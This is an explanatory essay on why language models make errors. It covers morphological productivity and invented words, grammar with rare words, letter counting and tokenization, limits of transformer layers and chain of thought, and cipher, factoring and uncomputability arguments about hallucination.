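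A model must also do more than recognize the type of question. It should state a title only if it has stored that title, but it can state an inequality it has never seen if it can work out that the inequality is true. The error-free program that Kalai and colleagues describe has this distinction built in, because it does sums with a calculator and looks up facts in a database. A language model would have to make the distinction itself, in ordinary text where calculations and arbitrary facts often appear in the same sentence.

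## Grammar and new words: rules with exceptions

Most sentences a model writes do not appear in its training text, yet few contain grammatical mistakes. Kalai and colleagues explain that spelling and parentheses follow consistent patterns, so errors in them disappear as models get larger. The *Nature* article from OpenAI and Georgia Tech makes the same point about grammar.

A limited text can be enough to learn a rule such as subject-verb agreement. A thousand nouns and a thousand verbs make a million possible pairs. A learner who knows the forms of those 2,000 words and one rule for combining them can get nearly all the pairs right, including those it has never seen.

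Spelling is less clearly governed by rules. A writer can close the parentheses in any sentence by counting the open ones, but has to have seen the word "receipt" to know that it contains a "p". Models spell "receipt" correctly because it appears often in text, and they rarely get the capitals of countries wrong for the same reason. Language therefore combines rules with many facts about individual words.

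### Words that occur once

Linguists have their own use for Turing's estimate. Since the early 1990s they have used it to measure how readily people form new words with a given prefix or suffix, which they call its productivity. Baayen, in *Corpus linguistics in morphology*, defines one such measure as

P = n₁ / N

where n₁ is the number of words with the ending that occur exactly once in a collection of texts, and N is the total number of times that words with the ending occur. As Säily (2011), in *Variation in morphological productivity in the BNC*, explains, P approximates the probability that the next use of the ending will be in a word the texts do not yet contain. If we treat each use of the ending as a training example, P is the singleton rate.

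Hay and Baayen (2001), in *Parsing and Productivity*, calculated P for 80 English prefixes and suffixes in a corpus of about 18 million words. They counted only words with a simple base, such as "softness" but not "carelessness". The total uses below are estimates from other figures they published.

| Ending | Different words | Words seen once | Total uses | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -like | 367 | 270 | about 710 | 0.381 |
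| -ness | 483 | 128 | about 16,700 | 0.008 |
| -ity | 288 | 33 | about 32,000 | 0.001 |
| -th | 30 | 1 | about 20,000 | 0.00005 |

In the next 1,000 uses of each ending, one would expect about eight -ness words new to the corpus, but only one new -ity word. For -like, more than a third of uses would at first be new words.

Anyone who knows the word "garlic" and the ending -like can form "garlic-like" without having seen it. If words ending in -like were as arbitrary as birthdays, a calibrated model would get about 38% of them wrong. The statistic that predicts errors about birthdays predicts valid new words here, because a model can derive the missing words from what it has seen, as it can with comparisons of numbers.

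A model that makes up a word also has more ways to be right than one that guesses a birthday. Any well-formed word is valid, so the model does not have to predict which new word will appear next, whereas only one of 365 dates is a given person's birthday.

The ending -th, as in "warmth" and "strength", gives few errors for a different reason. People hardly ever form new words with it, so a model needs to know only a short list of common ones, though Baayen found "coolth" in a text about a building in Harare that stores cool night air for the next day. The ending -ity is in between. Säily notes that it attaches almost exclusively to words of French or Latin origin, while -ness also attaches freely to other words, so forming a new word in -ity requires some knowledge of its base.

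P also matches how readily people make up new words. In a Dutch corpus of 42 million words, Baayen counted 985 different words with the verb prefix *ver-* but only 370 with *-ster*, which forms nouns for women who do something. But P was higher for *-ster* (0.031) than for *ver-* (0.001). When Baayen gave people five minutes to list words of each type, they made up many more new words with *-ster* than with *ver-*.

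The estimate assumes that each word has a constant probability of appearing. Pierrehumbert and Granell (2018), in *On hapax legomena and morphological productivity*, studied 133 word beginnings and endings in Wikipedia and found that this assumption fails, because a technical term such as "interaural" may occur many times in one article and hardly ever elsewhere. Still, counts of words that occurred once in samples of about 3 million words explained more than 80% of the variation in how many very rare words each beginning or ending had in the full 1.24 billion words. This supports the ranking of endings more than the exact values of P.

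Place names show that a high count is not enough to judge whether new items are safe to generate. In Pierrehumbert and Granell's data, -ville is 17 times as productive as -shire in names, but Wikipedia's editors recorded those places rather than inventing them. A model can easily form a plausible new name in -ville, but whether a town of that name exists is an arbitrary fact.

### Models and invented words

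Psychologists test whether children know a rule by asking them to apply it to an invented word. In the original test, a child saw a creature called a "wug", then two of them, and had to say "wugs". Because the word is new, the child cannot have memorized its plural.

In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked six models and 160 people to form the plurals of made-up nouns. The nouns, 30 in each of four languages, were real ones with the first consonant changed, such as "sottle" and "mucumber" in English. The models were about as accurate as the people.

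*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tested how three models choose between "a" and "an", which depends on whether the next word begins with a vowel sound. The researchers invented 500 tokens that the models had never seen in training and placed them in Chinese sentences for the models to translate into English. They then varied the part of each token's internal representation that encodes this sound. On average, this strongly shifted the choice of article in all three models. The models could not have memorized an article for these tokens, so they must have generalized from other words.

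A model could generalize to new words without a strict rule, by comparing each new word with similar ones it has stored and treating it the same way. Rules and analogy give the same answers for regular patterns, so Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked at a less regular one, the choice between -ity and -ness.

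Researchers made up 50 adjectives for each of four endings and tested GPT-J, an older open model with public training data. They checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them appeared in that data. Adjectives in -able nearly always form nouns in -ity, and GPT-J preferred -ity for 89% of the invented ones. For invented adjectives in -ish, it preferred -ness more than 99% of the time, with rare slips such as "turgeishity".

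Adjectives ending in -ive and -ous can form nouns with either -ity or -ness. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-J's choices for these adjectives with those of two simpler programs trained on the same words, one that infers rules and one that relies on similarity to stored examples. The similarity program did best when common words counted for more, matching GPT-J on 69% of choices for -ive and 70% for -ous. The best version of the rule program matched 66% of each. For the made-up adjective "pepulative", for example, both GPT-J and the similarity program chose -ness, probably because "manipulativeness" is much more common in the data than "manipulativity" (1,544 occurrences against 26).

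These gaps are small, and the one for -ive is not statistically significant. Real words provide stronger evidence. Even for the most regular endings, GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occurred more than 100 times in its training data than about nouns that occurred at most 10 times. A rule that ignores individual words would not produce this difference.

Analogy, like the heuristics that models use for arithmetic, is good enough if it gives valid words, and it does for the regular endings. For the other endings, both forms are possible English words, so an unusual choice is not a falsehood. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of 22 native speakers on 96% of the invented adjectives ending in -able and all of those in -ish, but on only 44% of those in -ive and 40% of those in -ous. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the low figures to the influence of frequent words on the model. People seem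 to generalize from the number of different words that follow a pattern, regardless of how common each word is.

### Grammar with rare words

A model that has learned grammatical rules should apply them to rare words too. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests this with pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The test covers 67 types of contrast, with 1,000 pairs for each at three levels of word frequency. The common words occur about 3 to 300 times per million words of text, and the rarest occur once every 6 million to 60 million words.

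Rare words made the sentences much less probable but hardly changed which one the models ranked higher. Seven base models scored between 75.7% and 78.6% with common words and between 73.9% and 77.7% with the rarest. No model's score fell by more than 2.6 percentage points.

The losses were concentrated in contrasts that depend on a fact about a particular word. In one pair, the correct sentence is "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself", and the wrong one swaps the two nouns. The right choice depends on the fact that a bhikkhuni, a Buddhist nun, is a woman. Another pair depends on the fact that someone can be "lugged" by a gasman but not "lolled" by one. The median change was −2.7 points for syntax and −2.8 for semantics, but +0.4 for contrasts in the forms of words, such as "these dealerships" against "this dealerships". In that example, the plural ending shows which word is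 right, even if the noun is rare.

The scores seem to conflict with the claim that regular errors disappear with scale. The models failed on more than a fifth of the pairs even with common words, and size made little difference. Llama 3.1 scored 75.7% with 8 billion parameters and 75.9% with 70 billion, and the larger Qwen2.5 model did slightly worse than the smaller one. However, White and Arase caution that a sentence's probability also depends on its length, word choice and how natural it sounds. Many of the test sentences are so odd that a model would almost never write either version, so preferring the wrong one does not necessarily lead to errors in ordinary text.

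### Why most exceptions do little harm

The past tense of "bake" follows from a rule, but a learner can't use that rule to work out that the past tense of "take" is "took". An irregular form is an arbitrary fact inside a system of rules, although similar words sometimes share an irregular pattern, as in "kept" and "slept".

English has few irregular verbs, but people use them often. Baayen reports counts for 1,600 simple verbs in a corpus of 18.5 million words. The 146 irregular verbs occurred 1,793,949 times, an average of about 12,300 each, and the 1,454 regular verbs occurred 732,552 times, an average of about 500 each. If most irregular forms appear thousands of times, hardly any are singletons, and the theorem on arbitrary facts gives no reason to expect errors.

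People have to learn the exceptions too. They remember the irregular forms of common verbs but tend to replace those of rare verbs with regular ones. Hofmann and colleagues give "writhe", "flay" and "spew" as examples of verbs that used to be irregular. The exceptions that survive are mostly those that a person hears often enough to remember, and a large model is trained on far more text than any person encounters. Even a word that occurs once in 60 million words would appear more than 16,000 times in a trillion.

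Some exceptions follow rules of their own. The Spanish verb *poner* ("to put") has an unexpected "g" in *pongo* ("I put"), but the same stem appears throughout the present subjunctive, so someone who knows *pongo* and *ponga* can derive *pongas*. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) reports that models trained on Spanish verbs learned this pattern, but that none extended it to invented verbs the way 107 native speakers had.

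### Where exceptions should cause errors

When a model needs a form that its training text does not contain and applies the regular rule, it is wrong only if the word is an exception. If 1% of the verbs it writes require an unseen form and 2% of those are irregular, it gets 0.02% of verbs wrong, or one in 5,000. The error rate is the missing mass multiplied by the share of exceptions, whereas for birthdays it is close to the whole missing mass. The model will state these few wrong forms as confidently as a wrong guess about Frank's soup, because the regular form is usually right.

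The gender of nouns leaves more room for error. In German, the word for "spoon" is masculine, "fork" is feminine and "knife" is neuter. Some endings reveal the gender, such as *-ung*, which marks feminine nouns, but many nouns have to be learned individually. A single example with the right article can be enough. But a noun may appear several times in the plural without revealing its gender, because the plural article *die* is the same for all three. A word can therefore occur more often in the training text than the fact a model needs to learn about it.

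Such gaps should matter most in languages with little text, where even ordinary words may be rare in the training data. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) tests subject-verb agreement with more than 128,000 sentence pairs in 101 languages. According to *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026), the 42 models tested did well in languages with plenty of text and much worse in those with little. Larger models were consistently better than smaller ones, but their scores also dropped sharply in languages with little text.

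This drop could mean that the models had too few examples to learn the rules, or that they had learned the rules but not the number or gender of particular nouns. Invented words help separate the two explanations, because no model can have stored facts about them. In Pantelidou and colleagues' test, the models were more accurate in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek, which suggests that they had learned the plural rules themselves less well in the smaller languages.

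Pantelidou and colleagues conclude that the amount of training text matters more than the complexity of the grammar. Four languages are too few to settle this, especially since the researchers used the number of speakers as a substitute for the amount of text. English ranks first and Spanish second in both simplicity and number of speakers, so the two rankings differ only in the order of Catalan and Greek. The paper cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT-3.5 formed plurals of invented words better in German than in English, although English has simpler plurals and far more text.

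## A pronoun and the letters of a word: rules the model cannot express

A model trained on too little text may never learn how a language forms its plurals. More text would help, but not if the model has no way to apply the rule. Similarly, someone who can only draw straight lines cannot separate the points inside a circle from those outside it, however many labeled points they have.

Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a "poor model". They use the same term for a milder case, in which the model class can express the rule but the trained model doesn't follow it. The small open models that could not compare numbers in mixed notation are an example of the milder case, since fine-tuning corrected most of their errors without changing their design.

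### The best model in a class

To find out what a class can express, take every possible setting of a model's parameters and every cut-off t between 0 and 1. Each combination gives a classifier for the Is-It-Valid test, which answers "valid" if the model gives a response a probability above t. Let G be the set of all these classifiers. The lowest error rate that any of them reaches on the test is

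opt(G) = minimum, over all g in G, of the probability that g misclassifies a random test item

If opt(G) is large, more training data cannot solve the problem, because even the best parameters misclassify many items. Every trained model gives a classifier that belongs to G, so err_iiv is never below opt(G), and we can put opt(G) in its place in the general inequality:

err ≥ 2·opt(G) − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

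For questions with few possible answers, where this bound is weak, Kalai and colleagues' multiple-choice theorem does better. It assumes exactly one valid response per question, which rules out "I don't know". If every question has at least C choices,

err ≥ 2·(1 − 1/C)·opt(G)

With nine choices and opt(G) = 0.2, the general inequality gives 0.275 − δ and the new one gives 0.356. The new bound doesn't include the calibration gap δ, so it also applies to post-trained models, as long as they always pick an answer. opt(G) can't exceed 1/2, since a classifier that rejects everything is wrong on only half of the test. At that maximum, the bound is 1 − 1/C, the error rate of blind guessing.

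### Proof by a random cut-off

In the proof, the cut-off t is uniformly random between 0 and 1, so the classifier accepts each response with the probability that the model gives it. A response with probability 0.7, for example, is above the cut-off 70% of the time.

Suppose a question has four choices and the model gives the right one probability 0.7, so it errs 30% of the time. Half of the time, the test presents the right answer, which the classifier rejects with probability 0.3. The other half of the time, it presents one of the three wrong answers at random. Their probabilities add up to 0.3, so the classifier accepts the one presented with probability 0.1 on average. Its expected error is

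½ · 0.3 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.2

With C choices, the same calculation gives ½·err + ½·err/(C − 1), or err·C/(2(C − 1)). At least one cut-off must do as well as this average over all cut-offs, so opt(G) is no larger. Rearranging gives the theorem. In the example, the bound is 2 · ¾ · 0.2 = 0.3, which equals the model's error rate.

We can use the same calculation to find an upper bound on opt(G). If one model in a class errs on 3% of four-choice questions, opt(G) is at most 2%. A single good model is therefore enough to show that a class can express a rule. Failures are less informative because better parameters might exist that nobody has found, so showing that opt(G) is large requires a proof about the whole class.

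### Two words of context

Such a proof is easy for trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s. Kalai and colleagues use two equally common prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The possible responses are "her mind" and "his mind".

Both prompts end in "out of", and a trigram model predicts the next word from only those two words. It must therefore give "her" the same probability, q, after both prompts. It is wrong with probability 1 − q when the subject is "She" and q when the subject is "He", so its average error is 1/2 for any q.

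The theorem gives the same figure. A classifier based on a trigram model must either accept "her mind" after both "She" and "He" or reject it after both, so it is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same is true for "his mind". So opt(G) = 1/2, and with C = 2 the bound is 2 · ½ · ½ = 1/2.

This argument holds for any amount of training data. Even from a trillion sentences, a trigram model could learn only how often "her" and "his" follow "out of". If 70% of the sentences had "He" as the subject, the best policy would be to always write "his", which would be wrong 30% of the time. A rule can therefore have a low VC dimension, and so need few examples, even though a given class of models cannot express it.

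The subject is eight words back, so a model that uses the previous eight words could get the pronoun right. But models of this type keep a separate count for each word sequence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 100 million two-word contexts and 10^32 eight-word ones, nearly all of which would be missing from any training text. The wider model can express the rule but has to learn it separately for each sentence, so its errors now come from missing information.

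Kalai and Vempala remark that hallucination was not a major problem for trigram models, because they mostly produced gibberish. A model has to get almost everything else in a sentence right to state a plausible falsehood. "She was out of his mind" would mislead few readers, but the theorem treats it the same as any other error.

### Counting the letters in a word

Current models rarely get such pronouns wrong, but many have trouble counting letters. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give just the number if it knew. It answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7.

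The usual explanation is that models receive text as tokens rather than letters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that they use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary of tokens from frequent pieces of text. Each token reaches the model as a number that does not show its spelling. Kalai and colleagues give the example that "DEEPSEEK" might be divided into D/EEP/SEE/K. Even though D is a separate token here, the model can count the Ds correctly only if it has learned that the other three tokens contain none.

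Tokens make counting letters harder, but a model can still express the rule. The vocabulary is finite, so a model can learn the spelling of every token as a fact and then add up how many times the letter appears in each one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, counted the Ds correctly by spelling the word and checking each letter. In the passage that Kalai and colleagues quote, it left out one of the Es, which would have made a count of Es wrong but did not affect the count of Ds.

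Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is the better model for this task, assuming that it and V3 had similar training data. They think the rarity of such questions in training text matters less as an explanation for V3's failure, since reasoning models count letters correctly.

### Are tokens to blame?

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. One task was to count the characters in a string. When the models answered without written reasoning, they were right for 97.7% of English words that were a single token, but only 46.2% of those with six or more tokens.

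The high score on single-token words suggests that the models had learned the lengths of common tokens and made mistakes when they had to add several lengths. If hidden spelling were the main obstacle, single-token words would probably be the hardest, because the model receives no information about their parts. But words with many tokens are also longer and rarer, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

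Larni and colleagues compared English words with random strings of matched length. Tokenizers cut the random strings into smaller pieces, with 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for the words. Across all the tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. This supports the view that larger tokens make the task harder, and it counts against the idea that models do worse on strings simply because they are unfamiliar.

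*CharBench* (2025) found a weaker effect of tokenization. When models counted a particular letter, their accuracy depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred and less on how the tokenizer had divided the word. Both results are compatible with models that have learned the spelling of most tokens but count unreliably.

### Results with written reasoning

*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) uses tasks closer to practical work, such as masking the digits of phone numbers. The next table shows the share of exactly correct answers from two models that answer directly, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4, and two that reason in writing first, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.

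| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out a text as keystrokes | 86% | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Working out a text from keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Masking sensitive numbers | 54% | 96% | 59% | 98% |
| Converting DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 77% | 85% | 32% | 97% |
| Encoding and decoding ciphers | 30% | 43% | 25% | 40% |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 could already spell out most texts, so they had information about the letters, but they could not use it within a direct answer. The comparison between the two DeepSeek models is more informative than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in many ways besides reasoning.

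The improvement requires many more tokens. On the keystroke tasks, R1 used about 2,100 per answer, compared with 21 for V3. Reducing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from high to low cut its accuracy at restoring text with altered characters from 47% to 20%. But accuracy eventually declined as the models' reasoning grew longer.

Reasoning did not reliably help smaller models. Two models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate R1's reasoning, never worked out a text from its keystrokes. In the tests by Larni and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B recognized palindromes less accurately with reasoning (88.6%) than without it (95.2%). The best score for copying out the text between two given character positions in a document of several hundred words was only 6.75%, from GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning. These are all fairly small models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest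 ones of late 2026.

Evidence about leading models in everyday use is mostly anecdotal. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced models counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly when asked directly, but small changes could still cause errors. Gemini, for example, failed when the word had an extra R and a parenthesis followed it. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on this question.

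In April 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many rs* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's official account had announced that it could count the rs in "strawberry", and that users then found ChatGPT failing on "cranberry". In June, Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, reported that Google's AI Overview kept finding Ps in "Google". If a model has memorized the answer for "strawberry", it has stored one more fact without learning to count, so there is no reason to expect it to succeed on "cranberry".

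### Two lookups in one layer

Researchers have tried to prove limits like the one for trigram models for transformers, the design behind most current models. A transformer consists of layers, each with several attention heads that gather information from other tokens. A head takes a weighted average over all the tokens in the prompt, with larger weights for tokens more relevant to the current one.

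*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another. For example, a prompt lists the mothers of n people, then the professions of n people, and ends with a question about the profession of John's mother. The model has to find that John's mother is Helen and that Helen is a doctor.

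Within one layer, the heads read the whole prompt at once. When they read the list of professions, they do not yet have the name Helen, so they would need to pass on enough information to answer for anyone on the list. Each head can pass on only d numbers, plus one that keeps track of the weights. With H heads and p bits per number, this comes to H(d + 1)p bits. A list that assigns one of n professions to each of n people takes n·log₂ n bits. If the list exceeds what the heads can pass on by R bits, then for random lists the layer's answer is wrong with probability at least

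R / (3n·log₂ n)

Suppose a layer has 96 heads with 128 numbers each, at 16 bits per number. It can pass on 198,144 bits, so the limit takes effect at about 14,000 people. With 100,000 people, the layer gives a wrong answer at least 29% of the time, whatever its parameters. Like opt(G), the bound therefore describes the whole class. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the argument to state-space models, a rival design, so the problem is not limited to attention.

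But real models have many layers, so one layer can find Helen and the next can look up Helen's profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't hold for more than one layer. They give a separate argument for deeper models, based on how little working memory a transformer with a fixed number of layers needs. If certain widely accepted conjectures in complexity theory are true, no such model can reliably solve problems like evaluating a large circuit of logic gates once the prompt is long enough, though the argument doesn't establish how long that is.

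Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit that needs no conjecture. For a particular task with L functions applied in sequence, a transformer with L layers fails whenever

H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. A transformer with just one more layer can solve the same task, and its size needs to grow only very slowly with n. But the theorem excludes no model of realistic size. For one layer and a prompt of a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 2.4, while H·d·p in the example above is 196,608. The result shows how the task becomes harder in principle, but it does not predict where current models will fail.

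Peng and colleagues recount an earlier limit that also turned out to matter little. Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers cannot recognize balanced parentheses in general, but the proof seems to apply only to unrealistically long inputs. Other researchers have since shown that transformers can handle parentheses reliably in practice.

### How many steps current models can take without writing

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested whether real models can combine facts by fine-tuning several, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. The models' design therefore allowed them to combine facts, and whether they did so depended on how they had learned those facts.

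More recent models do better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required them to answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of them and 34% of the three-step ones, though it may sometimes have reasoned before answering without showing it. On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance.

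Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table for each step, so it did not have to recall any facts. This task is close to the one Peng and colleagues analyzed, though with much shorter lists. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model made no errors with two or three steps and was right more than 75% of the time with four.

### Why writing out the steps helps

If a model writes "John's mother is Helen", the name becomes part of its input, and it needs only one more lookup to find Helen's profession. Writing out intermediate steps like this is called chain of thought. Chen and colleagues show that even a one-layer transformer can solve their task with L functions if it writes out L steps. Chain of thought thus enlarges the class of rules a model can express, without changing its parameters.

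Written steps do not remove every limit. Peng and colleagues prove that, for long enough chains of lookups, the number of steps a single layer needs grows at least in proportion to √(n/(H·d·p)), where n is again the number of items in the list.

Some of the benefit may come from the extra computation rather than from what the model writes. In Greenblatt's experiments, adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more tokens to process before it replies.

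### Telling a poor model from missing information

A better model trained on the same data can correct errors caused by a poor model, but not errors caused by missing information. A transformer trained on the same sentences as a trigram model can learn to match the pronoun to the subject. No model can learn a stranger's birthday from text that doesn't contain it or any clue to it, however many reasoning steps the model writes.

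The comparison requires models trained on the same data, which developers of commercial models rarely provide. A new model may count the Rs in "strawberry" correctly only because its training included the answer, so a fair test has to use words that nobody is likely to have asked about. A simpler test is to run one model with and without written reasoning, which keeps the parameters and the training data the same. If the error reliably disappears when the model reasons in writing, the model already had the information it needed.

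If the error remains, the cause is less certain. DeepSeek-R1 counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" but made up a title for Kalai's dissertation, though the dissertation may well have been in its training data. The *Nature* article from OpenAI and Georgia Tech suggests that invented references may also come from poor models, since a database of titles built from the same training data would be more reliable than a neural network. By that standard, limited memory is also a fault of the model, though written reasoning cannot make up for it. Some other questions have complete data and a known rule, but even a much better model would fail to answer them because the computation takes too long.

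## Decrypting a message: an answer that exists but cannot be computed in time

Two people who share a secret key can exchange messages that nobody else can read. Each encrypted message has one correct decryption, which anyone with the key can compute in a fraction of a second by following a fixed rule. Kalai and colleagues use such messages to show how a language model can make errors because the answer takes too long to compute without the key.

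### The encryption example

An encryption scheme has a set M of possible messages and a secret key S. The encryption function e_S turns a message m into a scrambled ciphertext, and the decryption function d_S reverses this, so that d_S(e_S(m)) = m. In a toy scheme, the key is a number, and encryption moves each letter that many places along the alphabet. With key 3, TUNA becomes WXQD. Only 25 different shifts change the message, so someone without the key could quickly try them all. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys.

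In the example, the training text consists of questions of the form "What is the decryption of h?" with their correct answers, but it does not include the key. Each answer r is a message drawn uniformly at random from M, and h is its ciphertext, e_S(r).

The Is-It-Valid test then pairs a ciphertext with its true message half the time and with a mismatched message otherwise. If the scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the two apart much better than a coin toss. Kalai and colleagues say that a classifier "β-breaks" the scheme if its error rate on the test is at most (1 − β)/2. A coin toss has β = 0, a classifier that is wrong 45% of the time has β = 0.1, and a perfect one has β = 1.

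Each question has two valid responses, the true message and "I don't know", and |M| − 1 wrong ones. If the model's own classifier does not β-break the scheme, then 2·err_iiv is more than 1 − β, and the general inequality gives

err ≥ 1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ

For 128-bit messages, the third term is about 6 × 10^−39. With β = 0.01 and a calibration gap of δ = 0.02, at least 97% of the model's output is wrong.

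A model that gives every message the same probability has δ = 0 and is right once in |M| attempts, so the bound could hardly be higher. The bound again places no limit on a model that always abstains, which here has δ = 1 because the training text contains no abstentions.

The inequality also implies that if a calibrated model with δ = 0 decrypted 60% of ciphertexts correctly, its classifier would be wrong on at most about 20% of the test. Checking the model's probability for a proposed message takes little time, so anyone with access to these probabilities could use them to break the cipher.

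The number of possible messages has to be large. If people encrypted only the 365 dates of the year with a fixed key, there would be 365 ciphertexts, and a few thousand examples would reveal nearly all of them. A model could memorize the list without learning anything about the cipher. With 128-bit messages, a trillion examples cover only about 3 × 10^−27 of the possible messages.

The messages also have to be random. If they were English sentences and the wrong options were random strings, a classifier could pick out the readable ones without decrypting anything.

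### Why a rule can look like no rule

Nearly every example in this training text is a singleton, as in the number-comparison case, where a learner needed only a few thousand examples to find the rule. The same formula applies to a cipher. Each of the 2^128 keys gives one possible rule, so about 9,300 examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence. Two examples should nearly always be enough to identify the key. A wrong key matches a given 128-bit message and ciphertext with a probability of about 2^−128, so about one wrong key still fits after the first example, and the second almost certainly eliminates it.

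The training data therefore contain all the information needed to decrypt every future message. But the formula assumes a learner who adopts a rule that agrees with the examples, and it does not account for the time needed to find one. A machine that tested 10^18 keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. A cipher is considered secure if nobody knows a method much faster than trying every key. Training on more computers hardly helps, because a training run of 10^27 operations that tested one key per operation would cover only one key in 340 billion.

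The decryption of a new ciphertext therefore looks as arbitrary as a stranger's birthday to a reader without the key. Every candidate seems equally likely, and other examples give no usable clue. A reader who has the key can work out the answer by following a rule. Whether a fact is arbitrary in practice can thus depend on how much computation the reader can do.

Of the three bounds, only the general inequality applies to decryption. The birthday theorem requires independent answers, but here a single key determines them all. The 2024 theorem assumes regularity, which fails because an ideal reasoner could infer the true decryption of an unseen ciphertext from the data with certainty.

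The result changes if the key is random, is as long as the message, and is never reused, as in a one-time pad. Every message of the right length is then consistent with the ciphertext, so even unlimited computation would not help. The decryption is an arbitrary fact in the strict sense, and errors come from missing information.

### Finding an answer and checking it

Most people would need some time to find the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633, but checking that 89 and 97 are correct takes one multiplication. When the product has many hundreds of digits, checking a proposed answer is still easy, but no published method can find the factors on ordinary computers in a reasonable time. The widely used encryption system RSA relies on this difficulty.

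Validity classification is therefore easy for factoring, and the inequality does not force any errors. A distribution that gives probability 1 to the correct pair of factors and 0 to everything else is, in the sense used by the theorems, a perfectly calibrated language model that never errs. Anyone can quickly compute the probability it gives to a proposed pair by multiplying the numbers and testing whether both are prime.

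Generating an answer from it, however, requires factoring the number. A real model must give probabilities for the first digit of a factor before it has written any of the answer, then for the second digit, and so on. If it could do this quickly and correctly, it could factor quickly. Predicting the next token can therefore be much harder than computing the probability of a complete answer.

A model will fail at factoring large numbers if no fast method exists, because a model that always answered and was nearly always right would itself be a fast method. This follows from the difficulty of factoring and doesn't depend on any theorem about calibration.

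Because factors are easy to check, the model can propose two, multiply them, and answer "I don't know" if the product is wrong. If it guessed 83 and 104, it would get 8,632 and could withhold the answer. It can therefore avoid stating false factors even if it is bad at finding the right ones. For a random encrypted message, the model cannot check a guess this way. To avoid errors, it would have to recognize that the question asks for a decryption without a key and decline to answer all such questions.

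### Questions that no program can answer

A program with a few known pairs of messages and ciphertexts could eventually decrypt new ciphertexts by trying every key. Other problems are uncomputable, which means no program can solve every case of them correctly, however long it runs. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop.

In 2024, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli used uncomputability to argue that every language model must hallucinate. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a slightly stronger version of their theorem. They show that correct answers can be assigned to questions in such a way that every language model is wrong on infinitely many of them, regardless of its design, training method or amount of data.

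The proof is a diagonal argument. A language model is a computer program, and every program is a finite string of symbols, so all possible models fit into one infinite list. Questions are finite strings too, so they can also be listed. We can then define the correct answer to the nth question as the first string, in some fixed order, that none of the first n models gives. The table shows this for three models and three questions, with single letters as answers.

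| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Answer defined as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | a | b |
| 2 | b | a | c | c |
| 3 | a | c | b | d |

Model 1 is wrong on every question, Model 2 is wrong from the second question on, Model 3 is wrong from the third on, and so on. Each model on the list is therefore wrong on all but finitely many questions. No program can compute the correct answers, because that program would also be on the list and so would get some of them wrong.

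Suzuki and colleagues say that researchers and journalists have cited such results as evidence that people must live with hallucinations. They object that the argument cannot explain the errors that trouble users. Most mathematical functions are uncomputable, yet computers are useful because people mostly need the computable ones. The argument depends on correct answers constructed specifically to defeat every model, and there is no reason to think birthdays or book titles are like that.

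The theorem also requires that "I don't know" count as a hallucination on infinitely many questions. Otherwise, a program that always gave this answer would be an exception. But if a hallucination is defined as a plausible falsehood, an honest abstention is not an error. When a question can be neither proved nor disproved, Suzuki and colleagues also accept an answer that says so.

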